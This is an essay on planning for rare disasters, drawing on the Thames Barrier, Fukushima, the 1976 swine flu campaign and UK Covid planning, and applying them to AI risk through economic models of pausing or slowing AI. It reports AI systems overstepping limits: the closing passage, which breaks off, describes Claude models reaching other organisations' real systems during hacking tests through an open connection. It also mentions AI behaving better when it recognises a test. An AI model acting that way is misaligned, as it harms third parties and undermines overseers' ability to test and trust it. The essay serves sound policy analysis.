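Suppose London needs a flood defence measure in place by the time the water has risen by 80 centimetres, and the work takes 20 years. The work must start when the water has risen by 60 centimetres if it is rising by 1 centimetre a year, but at 50 centimetres if it is rising by 1.5. So the planners must watch the speed of the rise as well as its height. The most important of their ten indicators are sea level and the height of surge tides. Others include the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes at risk. The Environment Agency reviews these indicators every five years and revises the whole plan every ten, according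 to its *Taking an adaptive approach*.

London could wait at little risk or expense. The barrier already protected the city against floods expected less than once in 1,000 years, and fairly modest repairs could keep the system working for decades. Upgrading or replacing it would cost between £1.6 billion and £5.3 billion, so choosing the wrong design would be an expensive mistake. A city with weak defences would have been exposed to floods while it waited.

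The first full review, which the agency published in April 2023, brought some of the deadlines forward. The Environment Agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists the changes:

| Part of the plan | 2012 plan | 2023 update |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade defences upstream of the barrier | By 2065 | By 2050 |
| Decide what will replace or improve the barrier | By 2050 | By 2040 |
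| Time allowed for planning downstream upgrades | 5 years | 10–15 years |

The monitoring worked. It found that sea-level rise was accelerating and defences were deteriorating faster. But the agency gave a different reason for bringing the barrier decision forward by ten years, which was that planning and approval would take longer than the planners had assumed. The new or improved barrier still has to be working by 2070, so they have ten fewer years to learn before choosing. The choice has also become harder. The original plan favoured two options, but the costs and benefits of all the options are now much closer together, so the agency is keeping them all open and will reassess them by 2030.

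### How reliable does a warning have to be?

Sea level rise gives good warning because it is slow and anyone can measure it. An example shows how much worse a warning can be before waiting stops making sense. Suppose a government can buy protection against an AI disaster for 100 now or for 120 after a warning. If the danger is real, the protection averts a loss of 5,000. Monitoring for warnings costs 5 and has a 5 percent chance of giving a false alarm if there is no danger. If the government waits, it buys the protection whenever it gets an alarm.

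Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and w the share of dangerous worlds in which a warning comes in time. The expected cost of monitoring and waiting is

5 + (1 − p) × 0.05 × 120 + p × [w × 120 + (1 − w) × 5,000].

The first term is the cost of monitoring and the second is the cost of false alarms. The last term covers the dangerous worlds, where the government either buys protection in time or suffers the full loss. Building now costs 100 whatever happens, and doing nothing costs 5,000p on average.

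If p is 5 percent, doing nothing costs 250 and building now costs 100, so without monitoring the government should build now. Monitoring and waiting costs 260.7 − 244w, which is less than 100 only if w is more than about 66 percent. If p is 1.5 percent, doing nothing costs only 75, which is less than building now. Monitoring and waiting then costs 85.9 − 73.2w, which is less than 75 if w is more than about 15 percent.

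| Probability of danger | Best choice without monitoring | Timely warnings needed for monitoring to be better |
|---:|---|---:|
| 0.5% | Do nothing | 45% |
| 1.5% | Do nothing | 15% |
| 2% | Either | 11% |
| 5% | Build now | 66% |
| 10% | Build now | 84% |
| 20% | Build now | 93% |

Monitoring is most useful when the probability of danger is around 2 percent, where the government has no clear preference between building and doing nothing, and even a poor warning system is worth having. As the probability rises, the government needs better warnings to justify waiting, because each missed warning costs 5,000 and waiting saves at most 95. A government that knows only that the probability is between 1.5 and 5 percent can still safely wait if it is confident that warnings would come in time in more than 66 percent of dangerous worlds.

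Whether the warning comes in time matters much more than the higher price of late protection. If the probability of danger is 5 percent and warnings are perfect, the government could pay more than nine times as much for late protection and still do better by waiting. False alarms matter more when danger is unlikely. If they occurred in 20 percent of safe worlds instead of 5 percent, the share of timely warnings needed to justify waiting would rise from 66 to 73 percent if the probability of danger is 5 percent, and from 15 to 39 percent if it is 1.5 percent.

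### Slowing AI down in order to learn

In the example, the government either buys protection or doesn't. It could also control how fast a technology spreads and adjust the speed as people learn more about the risks. Economists have begun to model this for AI.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, imagine an economy whose industries can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some of the industries that adopted it will be unable to switch back. For instance, schools might find it impossible to remove chatbots from classrooms even after learning that they harm students. An industry should adopt the new technology once

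yearly gain > chance of disaster this year × chance of being unable to switch back × lasting loss.

Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one will ever come. In Acemoglu and Lensman's illustration, a new technology has a 20 percent chance of being disastrous at the start, and if it is, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, that chance has fallen to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. Industries should therefore adopt the technology gradually, starting with those where it could do the least harm. If half of the adopters could not switch back, and the damage would be one to five times an industry's output, full adoption should take about 40 years.

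If the new technology improves faster, the best period rises to almost 60 years. Faster improvement favors slower adoption in the model because a more capable technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and because a short delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. In industries where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, faster improvement is instead a reason to adopt sooner.

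In this model, private firms adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing its use according to the harm it could do in each industry, or temporarily banning it in the most dangerous ones. But they urge caution about their conclusions. Their planner learns at the same rate however many industries adopt the technology. If early use helped people learn to use it safely, or if regulators could prevent misuse in some other way, faster adoption might be better. The technology also improves at the same rate whether or not anyone adopts it, so the model supports slower use of AI but does not show whether companies should slow their research.

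*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that can learn about a technology by scaling it up, which risks irreversible harm, or by waiting, which delays the benefits. The regulator doesn't know what the firm will learn or exactly what the firm wants. It could tax the firm, cap the technology at a fixed level, or set a speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period. The paper proves that a speed limit that the regulator adjusts as it learns gives the best worst-case guarantee.

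In each period, the regulator sets the limit at the level it would choose for the technology if it were in charge and had only its own information. The firm may scale up to that limit without paying anything, but no further. No policy can guarantee a better result, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. If the firm does know more, it may choose to stay below the limit. The firm gives less weight to harm than society does, so any news bad enough to make it slow down is also a good reason for society to want it to.

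The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and nobody can reverse it once the firm has scaled it up.
- The firm knows at least as much as the regulator.
- The firm gives too little weight to harm, or gains more than society does when things go well.
- The regulator can enforce the limit.

The regulator also starts with a probability that the technology is harmful and uses it to set the limit. The "worst case" here concerns what the firm knows and wants, not how dangerous AI is, so a planner without such a probability cannot use the result. Koh and Sanguanmoo do not say what the limit should be for AI. In June 2026, they wrote that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight, since more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a lot from building them. They added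 that the world might still be some way from needing any policy action.

Under many policies, a regulator may announce a strict rule and later prefer to relax it, and a firm that expects this has less reason to comply. The adjustable speed limit avoids this problem in the model because, of the policies with the best guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have reason to replace. This result assumes a regulator who cares only about the public's welfare, but real regulators also have to deal with lobbying and elections.

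### A monthly limit on danger

Gan's model of a regulator that limits both risk and delay is closer to the proposals that AI companies and campaigners are discussing. The main scenario covers the period between the arrival of AI that can do all software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, defined as an irreversible loss of human control. The regulator promises to keep the risk below about 5 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies, and not to delay any stage of development by more than 12 months, because a rival could catch up in about that time.

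The two promises may be incompatible. Without any safety research, the final system would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the monthly limit, so researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. If a company put all its computing power into safety research, each halving would take nearly three months at the assumed productivity, and the whole job would take 17.2 months. The deadline allows 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 months of delay. Dividing 17.2 by 30 gives Gan's minimum productivity for safety research, 0.57 of the assumed level, below which no policy can keep both promises.

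The company has to meet that threshold and also develop the new systems, so Gan tests a two-stage policy. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its computing power into safety research. It then follows its original development path, a year late. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so development needs only an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest can still go to safety.

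This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that level, it leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed scenario. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of the services they would have received over five years. The company serves nobody for the first two years, until development is complete. If research is between 0.57 and 0.69 times as productive as assumed, it is not known whether any policy keeps both promises.

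Customers would lose much less under the policy if the regulator knew more about how productive safety research is. If the regulator were sure that this research was at least as productive as the scenario assumes, the first stage could last 7.5 months and customers would lose 4.1 percent of the five-year value. But if half of what researchers learned from early systems no longer applied to later ones, the two-stage policy would need safety research to be more productive than the scenario assumes.

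Gan acknowledges that these numbers are judgments rather than estimates. Most of them come from an example by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. Its 75 percent figure is far above the medians in the survey of AI researchers. Gan finds that the productivity thresholds stay the same with a lower starting risk, but only because the monthly limit becomes stricter in proportion. If the starting risk were 10 percent and the limit stayed at about 5 percent a month, the same calculation would put the minimum productivity at about 0.2 instead of 0.57.

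A monthly limit can also be weaker than it sounds. A company whose risk stayed at this limit for all 30 months would have about a 77 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, slightly higher than if it had moved at full speed. The two-stage policy does much better because its monthly risk stays far below the limit most of the time. A limit on the total risk over the whole period would make clearer how much risk the public was being asked to accept.

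Waiting helps only if someone learns something useful in the meantime. Otherwise, slowing down can increase the danger. One proposal would require companies to reserve fixed minimum shares of their computing power for safety research and for customers, which would leave less for development. If the safety research proved useless, this rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points in the scenario, because companies would spend longer operating dangerous systems.

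### Why a warning might come too late

In Gan's scenario, AI improves slowly for about a year and then very quickly. Three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. At full speed, the danger passes the monthly limit just after month 13. If a government needed six months to agree on a pause and enforce it, it would need the warning by about month 7, when there might be little sign of danger.

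A pause that starts late does less good because it can't undo risks people have already taken. A 12-month pause at the beginning, with development computing power moved to safety research, would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 percent. The same pause would do more harm than good if it started after month 16.7, because companies would still be operating a very dangerous system while they waited.

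Starting the pause later could help because more capable AI may make safety research more productive, and research on early systems may not apply to later ones. If safety research became three times as productive over the period and half of the early knowledge was lost, the best time to start the pause would be just after month 9. But starting then would only reduce the chance of catastrophe to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause, and a planner who waited might miss the best time.

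The London planners faced the same problem on a much slower timescale, and they still had to bring the barrier decision forward by ten years. They also considered buying land early for structures they might never build. Spending a little early to be able to act faster later can be worthwhile. In the warning example, suppose the danger is 5 percent likely and warnings come in time in only half of the cases where it is real. Waiting then costs 138.7, so the government should build now for 100. But suppose it could spend 20 on emergency powers, trained staff and signed contracts, and this made warnings timely in 80 percent of those cases. Waiting would then cost 85.5, including the 20, and would be the better choice.

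### Why a warning might be hard to read

Tide gauges directly measure the water level that determines whether London floods. Gan assumes that outside assessors can supply the monthly probability of an AI catastrophe, but no instrument measures it, so they would have to infer it from tests and incidents. An AI system that recognised a test might also behave better during it than it would elsewhere.

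Even a fairly good alarm would often be wrong. In the example with a 5 percent probability of danger, suppose warnings come in 66 percent of dangerous worlds. An alarm raises the probability of danger to about 41 percent, so it is more likely to be false than true. With a 1.5 percent probability of danger and warnings in 15 percent of dangerous worlds, about 96 percent of alarms would be false. The government should still act on every alarm, because protection costs 120 and even a 4 percent chance of losing 5,000 is an expected loss of 200.

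A lack of disasters can also mislead people. Acemoglu and Lensman treat every year without a disaster as good news, which is reasonable if a disaster could have happened in any of those years. But if AI becomes dangerous only above some level of ability, the years before it reaches that level provide very little evidence about the danger. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) warn that when harms are rare and extreme, as with a pandemic or a market crash, a developer who sees no disaster becomes a little more confident and continues, although a regulator with the same information would have stopped. They show that a tax that rises steadily with the scale of research can fail very badly in this situation. A fixed limit prevents the worst results, and the regulator can raise it when its own evidence improves.

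### Why people might ignore a warning

The people who see a warning first may have little reason to report it. Koh and Sanguanmoo note in the 2024 paper that the people best placed to learn about a technology's dangers are often the scientists and companies developing it, who may want to go further than a regulator would allow. A company that finds a worrying result would itself bear the losses from a pause, and it may believe, perhaps correctly, that a rival will continue anyway.

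Officials have reason to hesitate when an alarm comes, because the losses from acting are certain and immediate, and after several false alarms few officials will want to accept them again. Suppose that in the warning example, with a 5 percent probability of danger, the government acts on only 80 percent of alarms. Waiting is then better than building now only if timely warnings come in 82 percent of the cases where the danger is real, instead of the 66 percent needed when the government acts on every alarm. If it acts on fewer than about 65 percent of alarms, waiting is worse even when every warning comes in time.

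A government is more likely to act on a warning if it sets a trigger in advance, specifying what will count as a warning, who must act on it and where the money will come from. But a later government can usually cancel the trigger, and will be most tempted to do so when the required response is expensive. A planner who expects that to happen should count those warnings as missed and buy more of the protection now.

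## How have planners prepared too much or too little?

About three years before the tsunami of March 2011, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), which ran the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, received a warning. It asked for more research and left the plant unchanged in the meantime. By contrast, the US government responded to a new strain of flu in 1976 by vaccinating more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came.

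### The higher estimate at Fukushima

The engineers who designed the Fukushima Daiichi plant in the 1960s assumed that no tsunami there would be higher than 3.1 metres. That was the height recorded at a nearby port after a 1960 earthquake in Chile, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's report *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*. There were no records of a large tsunami at the site, and the engineers took that as support for the low figure. Engineers in other countries commonly assumed that an earthquake stronger than any on record would strike as close to the plant as possible. The designers of the first two reactors at Fukushima mostly relied on regional records without adding that margin. In 1967, TEPCO also cut the 35-metre bluff at the site down by 25 metres to save money and make it easier to bring in equipment, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2014).

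| Date | Tsunami height | Basis |
|---|---:|---|
| 1960s | 3.1 m | Wave recorded at a nearby port |
| 2002 | 5.7 m | Standard method of Japan's civil engineers |
| 2008 | 15.7 m | Trial calculation from a government earthquake assessment |
| 2009 | 6.1 m | Standard method with newer data on tides and the seabed |
| March 2011 | About 14–15 m | The actual tsunami |

The standard method assumed that no tsunami-causing earthquake would occur in the stretch of ocean trench directly off Fukushima. A government research body had disagreed in 2002, and the trial calculation followed its approach. After the 2009 estimate, TEPCO raised the motors of some cooling pumps. After the much higher trial estimate, it asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the method. That review was unfinished when the tsunami came, and the regulator had not told TEPCO to act sooner.

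TEPCO had some reason to ask for a review. The method was new, and TEPCO's executives later argued in court that the government's assessment was unreliable, as Fortune (2022) reported. But a review would not protect the plant from flooding, and some protection would have been fairly cheap. TEPCO could have moved some of the emergency generators uphill or made their rooms watertight. A court later put the damage from the accident at 13.3 trillion yen, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. At that size, a precaution costing, say, 10 billion yen pays for itself if it has one chance in about 1,300 of preventing the accident. TEPCO only needed to think the 15.7-metre figure might be right to justify such a step.

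The earthquake cut the Fukushima plant off from the power grid, and the tsunami then flooded most of its generators and electrical equipment. Three reactor cores melted, and more than 100,000 people had to leave their homes. Nuclear engineers rely on defence in depth, which means several layers of protection that should fail independently, but the flooding made the first three layers fail at once.

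Japan's parliament, the National Diet, set up its own inquiry. *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) called the accident "manmade". TEPCO and the regulators had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could black out the whole plant. The regulator had told operators that they need not plan for a total blackout because it was unlikely, then asked them to write the justification for that position. TEPCO resisted new rules because they might interrupt operations and weaken its position in lawsuits.

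The Onagawa plant, 120 kilometres to the north, was closer to the epicentre. Its owner, Tohoku Electric, had started from a forecast no better than TEPCO's, that tsunamis in the area averaged about 3 metres, but it built the plant 14.7 metres above the sea. The wave reached about 13 metres. The Mainichi Daily News' *Onagawa nuke plant saved from tsunami by one man's strength, determination* (2012) credits an engineer named Hirai, whose colleagues thought 12 metres was enough and derided the higher figure as excessive. Hirai also had the cooling system designed to keep drawing water if the sea pulled back before a wave. International inspectors found the plant's structures "remarkably undamaged", according to UN News' *Japanese nuclear plant ‘remarkably undamaged’ in earthquake* (2012).

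Onagawa was also lucky. The earthquake knocked out four of its five outside power lines, according to Eco-Business' *Japanese nuclear plant survived tsunami, offers clues*, and a wave two metres higher would have reached the buildings. Still, Hirai's safety margin did not depend on a better forecast, and raising a site is much cheaper before the power station is built.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

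Early in 1976, flu broke out among recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. One soldier died and about a dozen others fell ill with a strain related to a virus found in pigs. Blood tests suggested that a few hundred more had caught it, but no outbreak had appeared anywhere else. Scientists thought the strain resembled the one that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 50 million people worldwide.

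In March 1976, David Sencer, who ran the federal Center for Disease Control, recommended that the government vaccinate the whole population against swine flu. President Gerald Ford announced the campaign that month, Congress provided $135 million, and Theodore Cooper, the senior health official in charge, set a target of 95 percent of Americans. Vaccination began on 1 October. More than 40 million people had received the vaccine by mid-December, when officials suspended the programme because some recipients had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can paralyse and sometimes kills. The swine flu never returned, and later studies estimated the added risk of Guillain-Barré at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, or roughly 400 cases.

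Joseph Califano, the next health secretary, asked two Harvard professors, Neustadt and Fineberg, to find out what had gone wrong. Their main criticism, in the *Reflections* chapter of *The Swine Flu Affair*, is that Sencer's memo combined two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers needed an answer within about two weeks to buy enough eggs to grow the vaccine, but nobody had to decide in March whether to inject it. The government could have made the vaccine, stored it, and started injections only after a trigger that everyone understood, such as a second outbreak of a given size. Neustadt and Fineberg did not blame officials for taking the threat seriously.

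The epidemiologist Reuel Stallones told Neustadt and Fineberg how the scientific advisers reasoned at their key meeting. Their reasoning fits into a small decision table.

| | Pandemic | No pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccinate everyone | Health protected | Health protected |
| Do not vaccinate | Avoidable deaths | Health protected |

With these entries, vaccinating dominates, so the choice doesn't depend on how likely a pandemic is. But the top right entry is wrong, because vaccinating 200 million people against a disease that never arrives does harm, including side effects and a loss of trust in the next campaign. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that no pandemic was always the more likely outcome, so Sencer had the most reason to study that entry.

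One adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them change course, but nobody answered. By July there had been no new outbreak, but Ford had no grounds for reconsidering, because the March announcement had mentioned no condition except that a pandemic was possible, and it still was. Sencer and Cooper had refused on principle to estimate the probability. Neustadt and Fineberg would have preferred numbers, even rough ones, because two people who write down 2 percent and 20 percent will ask each other why. When experts refuse to give numbers, Neustadt and Fineberg recommend Alexander's question as the next best option.

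The case for waiting for a second outbreak is less clear than the case for separating the decisions. Suppose vaccination would save 100,000 lives in a pandemic, and waiting for a second outbreak would lose half of them. If the chance of a pandemic is 2 percent, vaccinating at once saves 1,000 more lives on average than waiting, which easily outweighs 400 cases of a disorder from which most patients recover. If months without an outbreak have lowered the chance to 0.1 percent, vaccinating at once saves only 50 more. Sceptical state officials told Neustadt and Fineberg that they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, but flu can cross a country faster than that.

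In 1976, the World Health Organization recommended waiting. According to *National and International Responses to Pandemic Threats and the "Lessons" of 1976* (2010), it did so largely because many member countries could not make enough vaccine, and because it worried about using unstable live-virus vaccines too early. Its policy also relied on patchy surveillance, which, according to the article, would probably have repeated the experience of the 1957 and 1968 pandemics. The advice turned out well, but might not have if the virus had spread.

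### Britain's single worst case

Before 2020, many people in Britain and abroad thought the UK was among the countries best prepared for a pandemic. In *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom*, the first report of the UK's public inquiry into Covid-19, Hallett (2024) concludes that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. The UK had officially recorded more than 225,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by June 2023.

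British officials planned for each kind of emergency around a reasonable worst case, the most severe scenario they judged plausible enough to prepare for. In 2019, their two scenarios for infectious disease were a flu pandemic that would kill 820,000 people and an outbreak of a new disease other than flu that would kill 200. The second figure came from the 2002–03 outbreak of SARS, a coronavirus disease that spread much less easily than Covid-19.

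The gap between 820,000 and 200 arose partly because only the second figure assumed that the disease would be controlled. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry found that the flu scenario left out any measures the government might take, because their effects were hard to predict, while the other scenario assumed that tracing patients' contacts would stop the outbreak. Planners had no scenario for a new disease that spread like flu and that contact tracing might slow, so nobody built a tracing system large enough to try to slow one.

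The UK government's only pandemic strategy dated from 2011. It assumed that half the population would fall ill and that 2.5 percent of those would die, or about 837,500 deaths in a population of 67 million. It told local planners to be ready to "cope with" up to 315,000 extra deaths in 15 weeks. It also assumed that a new virus almost certainly could not be stopped at the border or after it arrived. Matt Hancock, the health secretary when Covid-19 arrived, told the inquiry that this assumption was a bigger mistake than planning for flu. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, only partly agreed, because he thought a country also needs a plan for when prevention fails.

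Planners can sensibly leave countermeasures out of a scenario at first, as in the decision table for AI, but they then have to compare several possible responses. The British strategy contained little more than one. It did not mention suppressing an epidemic or examine lockdowns, although it allowed legal compulsion as a last resort. When the government imposed a lockdown in March 2020, nobody had worked out how it would affect schools, other patients or the economy. Output fell by 25 percent between February and April, partly because of the lockdown, and the whole pandemic is estimated to have cost the government more than £376 billion. The inquiry warns that a country without such analysis can overreact as easily as underreact and be unable to tell that it has done so.

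Katharine Hammond, who ran the government's emergency planning office from 2016 to 2020, defended the system, telling the inquiry that it was not reasonable to plan for everything and that her office did not have the staff to write several scenarios for each risk. That constraint was real, but the missing scenario, a coronavirus pandemic, was not far-fetched. Two coronaviruses, SARS and MERS, had caused outbreaks in the previous 20 years, and the inquiry rejects the claim that such a pandemic was unforeseeable. Several witnesses also wanted fewer detailed plans and more general capabilities, such as testing and spare hospital capacity, that would help against many diseases.

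Concentrating on one worst case can also slow the response once an emergency starts. Mark Sedwill, then head of the civil service, told the Covid inquiry that the government acted slowly in early 2020 because it focused too much on how likely the worst case was, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. The inquiry recommends a wider range of scenarios for each kind of risk. The government's 2022 assessment had already added more general scenarios for pandemics.

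### California lowers its extreme scenario

In 2018 California's Ocean Protection Council advised planners to consider an extreme scenario, called H++, for long-lived and critical projects such as power plants. H++ has the sea at San Francisco rising about 10 feet (3.1 metres) by 2100. The council did not assign it a probability. The scenario was based largely on research from 2016 suggesting that tall ice cliffs in Antarctica could collapse under their own weight much faster than scientists had thought.

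Later research made such a fast collapse look less likely this century, and the council removed H++ in 2024. In the highest of its five new scenarios, the sea rises 6.6 feet (2 metres) by 2100 and more than 3 metres by 2150, so the revision mostly moved the projected danger to a later date.

The cost of using the old figure depended on what a planner did with it. A planner who bought enough land to raise a sea wall later, keeping that option open as London's planners did, had lost little by 2024, but one who built the full wall at once had paid for an extra metre that might not be needed until the next century.

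Climate scientists have had a similar argument about emissions. RCP8.5 is the highest of four pathways they devised around 2010 for use in climate models. It assumes that coal use grows about fivefold by 2100. Many studies and news reports described it as "business as usual". In *Nature* in 2020, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters called this misleading, because policies at the time pointed to about 3°C of warming by 2100, well below the roughly 5°C of RCP8.5. They objected to presenting the pathway as the likely outcome, but not to studying it as a worst case. Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied the same year that total emissions since 2005 had closely matched RCP8.5, and that it remained useful for planning up to the middle of the century.

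The two disputes overlap because the 2018 guidance also gave probabilities for some of its figures, and many of these assumed RCP8.5. It gave a 1 in 200 chance of a 6.9-foot rise at San Francisco by 2100, but only if emissions followed that pathway. A reader who missed the condition would overstate the danger. The same thing happens whenever planners combine cautious assumptions. If two bad conditions are independent and each has a 1 in 20 chance, the chance of both occurring is 1 in 400. Planners may still want to prepare for that combination, but they should know how unlikely it is.

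### Why people fear some dangers and ignore others

In an experiment published in 2001 by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the typical participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of a painful electric shock and $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20 in cash, the typical participant would pay $1 and $18. People almost ignored the odds when they pictured the shock, but not when only money was at stake. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, found the same pattern in public reactions to anthrax, hazardous waste dumps and a pesticide used on apples. Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010), in *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, add that people who picture a frightening outcome also tend to exaggerate how much a precaution will help.

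Officials in 1976 had the 1918 flu pandemic in mind, and Neustadt and Fineberg think this kept them from giving enough thought to the more likely case. Sunstein's *Laws of Fear* describes a related habit called system neglect, in which people forget that a precaution can create new risks. System neglect fits the top right corner of the swine flu table fairly well.

People judge how common a danger is partly by how easily they can remember an example, so they tend to neglect dangers that nobody around them has experienced. But experience is a poor guide to rare events. A plant that runs for 40 years has a 92 percent chance of never being hit by a tsunami that comes once in 500 years. Fukushima's first reactor had been running for almost 40 years when the tsunami hit, and the International Atomic Energy Agency found that many people in Japan's nuclear industry and government had considered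 an accident on that scale unthinkable. British planning also followed the UK's own experience, in which flu had killed 228,000 people from 1918 to 1920, while SARS had infected four and killed none. Optimism adds to this neglect, and The New Republic's *Worst-Case Scenarios* gives it as one reason some people ignore official hurricane warnings.

AI catastrophe invites both mistakes, because films have made it vivid and nobody has lived through one.

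People also learn little from disasters that do not happen. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could have read 2000 as 1900. Governments and companies spent several years repairing them, and the US Commerce Department estimated the cost at about $100 billion for the United States. Very little went wrong on 1 January 2000, and people have disagreed ever since about whether the repairs worked or the danger had been exaggerated.

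The quiet night is weak evidence about whether the repairs were needed. Suppose someone thought beforehand that there was a 50 percent chance of serious danger without repairs, and that repairs would prevent the disaster 95 percent of the time. After seeing no disaster, that person should lower the 50 percent only to about 49, because a quiet night was likely whether or not the danger was real.

The Australian economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the money spent on fixing the Y2K bug was wasted, because countries such as Italy and South Korea, and many small businesses, had done far less and had few problems. Defenders of the spending reply that those countries relied less on old software and benefited from repairs that manufacturers had already made elsewhere. Some of the faults were serious. An unrepaired program at a Sheffield laboratory miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome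 for more than 150 pregnant women. The repairs to banks, power grids and hospitals were probably worthwhile, but it is much harder to defend checking every minor system before the deadline when those systems could have been fixed cheaply after they failed.

### Signs that were visible beforehand

The clearest sign of neglect at Fukushima was that a frightening tsunami estimate led to a study with no deadline and no protection in the meantime. Planners can ask of any such study what would happen if the danger is real but the study confirms it too late. For instance, an AI company that finds a dangerous ability in a model could restrict access while it investigates. Another sign at Fukushima was that one event could disable every backup. An engineer could have seen this from a drawing of the site without knowing how likely a large tsunami was.

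Planners should also worry when their worst case is only the worst event on record, as it was in the original Fukushima design and Britain's SARS scenario. A large gap between scenarios should worry them too. British officials had one scenario in which a disease killed 200 people and another in which a disease killed 820,000, and they could have asked what would happen in between. TEPCO's incentive to prepare too little was also visible, since it would have paid for new defences immediately, while much of the harm from an accident would fall on its neighbours.

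The swine flu plan showed several signs of overreaction. It included no criteria for stopping and no account of the harm from acting unnecessarily. It also tied a decision that could wait to one that could not. A planner can check for this last problem by writing down the latest date by which each step must begin. The US General Accounting Office, which reviewed the campaign in 1977, wanted health officials to set dates in advance for reconsidering such decisions. Neustadt and Fineberg add that these dates are of little use unless officials have also written down their assumptions. In 1976, officials assumed that one dose per person would be enough and that no new liability law would be needed. Children's doses became a problem, and insurers refused to cover the manufacturers until Congress passed a law. One senior health official told Neustadt and Fineberg that spending a day listing everything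 that could go wrong would have caught many of these problems.

These signs come from cases that are famous because they turned out badly. Many companies must have responded to an alarming estimate by ordering a slow study and suffered no harm, but nobody investigates those cases. The signs are a reason to look harder at a plan, but they don't prove it is wrong.

### Judging the decision without the outcome

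Suppose 100 plants each have a 5 percent chance of a disaster that would cost 100 times as much as preventing it. All of them should pay for prevention, because the expected loss is five times the cost of preventing it. If none does, about 95 will never have a disaster and their managers will look prudent, while the managers of the other five or so will face inquiries for making the same choice.

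Hirai's decision has the same problem in reverse. The extra height would look extravagant if no large tsunami had come during Onagawa's lifetime, and inadequate if the wave had reached 16 metres. The reasons for choosing 14.7 metres would have been no better or worse in either case.

Japanese judges have reached opposite conclusions about what TEPCO's executives should have done. In 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay the company 13.3 trillion yen. It found the 2002 earthquake assessment and the 15.7-metre estimate scientifically reliable, and held that nuclear operators must prevent even remotely possible accidents, according to The Asahi Shimbun's *‘Angry’ court ruling blasts former TEPCO execs’ inaction* (2022). In June 2025 the Tokyo High Court overturned that ruling. It held that the wave was not foreseeable and that, although TEPCO should have respected the assessment,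 the assessment was not enough to justify rushing to build tsunami defences, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

The judges had to decide whether individual executives owed 13 trillion yen, which calls for strong evidence. A planner can act on much weaker evidence, so an estimate too uncertain to establish that liability may still be a good reason to move a generator.

Hindsight also affects inquiries, because an investigator who knows that the wave reached about 15 metres will easily pick out the one estimate that matched it from all the lower ones. The best protection is a record made before the outcome. Neustadt and Fineberg wanted officials to publish their assumptions in advance, so that everyone could weigh them before the decision and remember them afterwards. If Sencer had written in March 1976 that there was a 10 percent chance of a pandemic, and that three months without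 an outbreak would reduce it to 1 percent, Ford would have had an estimate to reconsider in July. Critics could also have asked whether the 10 percent was reasonable, which is a fairer question than whether the pandemic came.

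## Which AI measures should be built for the worst case now?

TEPCO could have moved a few generators uphill without knowing how likely a great tsunami was. Some AI measures resemble that step, while others are closer to vaccinating a whole country before an outbreak. Four tests help to tell them apart:

1. Is there a credible route to the disaster?
2. Would the loss be irreversible?
3. Would a warning come too late to build the protection afterwards?
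4. Is the protection affordable, and free of grave dangers of its own?

Requiring a credible route excludes imagined horrors, as Hopster wanted. The question about cost reflects Rawls's condition that people give up little by playing safe. A planner should build a measure now if it passes all four tests, even if experts disagree about the odds. A measure that fails a test may still be worth having, but the planner has to defend it by expected value or tie it to a trigger.

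| Measure | Credible route? | Irreversible loss? | Warning too late? | Affordable and safe? | Build now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment and halt systems at AI companies | Yes | In the worst cases | Often | Yes, in research | Yes |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Yes | In the worst cases | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reporting and audits | Yes | In the worst cases | They help it come sooner | Yes | Yes |
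| Defence against cyberattack | Yes | Mostly no | Yes | Yes, for basic measures | Yes, on expected value |
| Defence against pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, except risky research | Yes |
| Legal power to order a pause | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Yes, with limits | Yes |
| Long pause or ban | Disputed | Yes | Probably | Disputed | Tests disagree |

### Models that broke into real systems

In September 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, about four cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude was taking hacking tests that required it to find secret information on a target machine. Claude was told in the prompts that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

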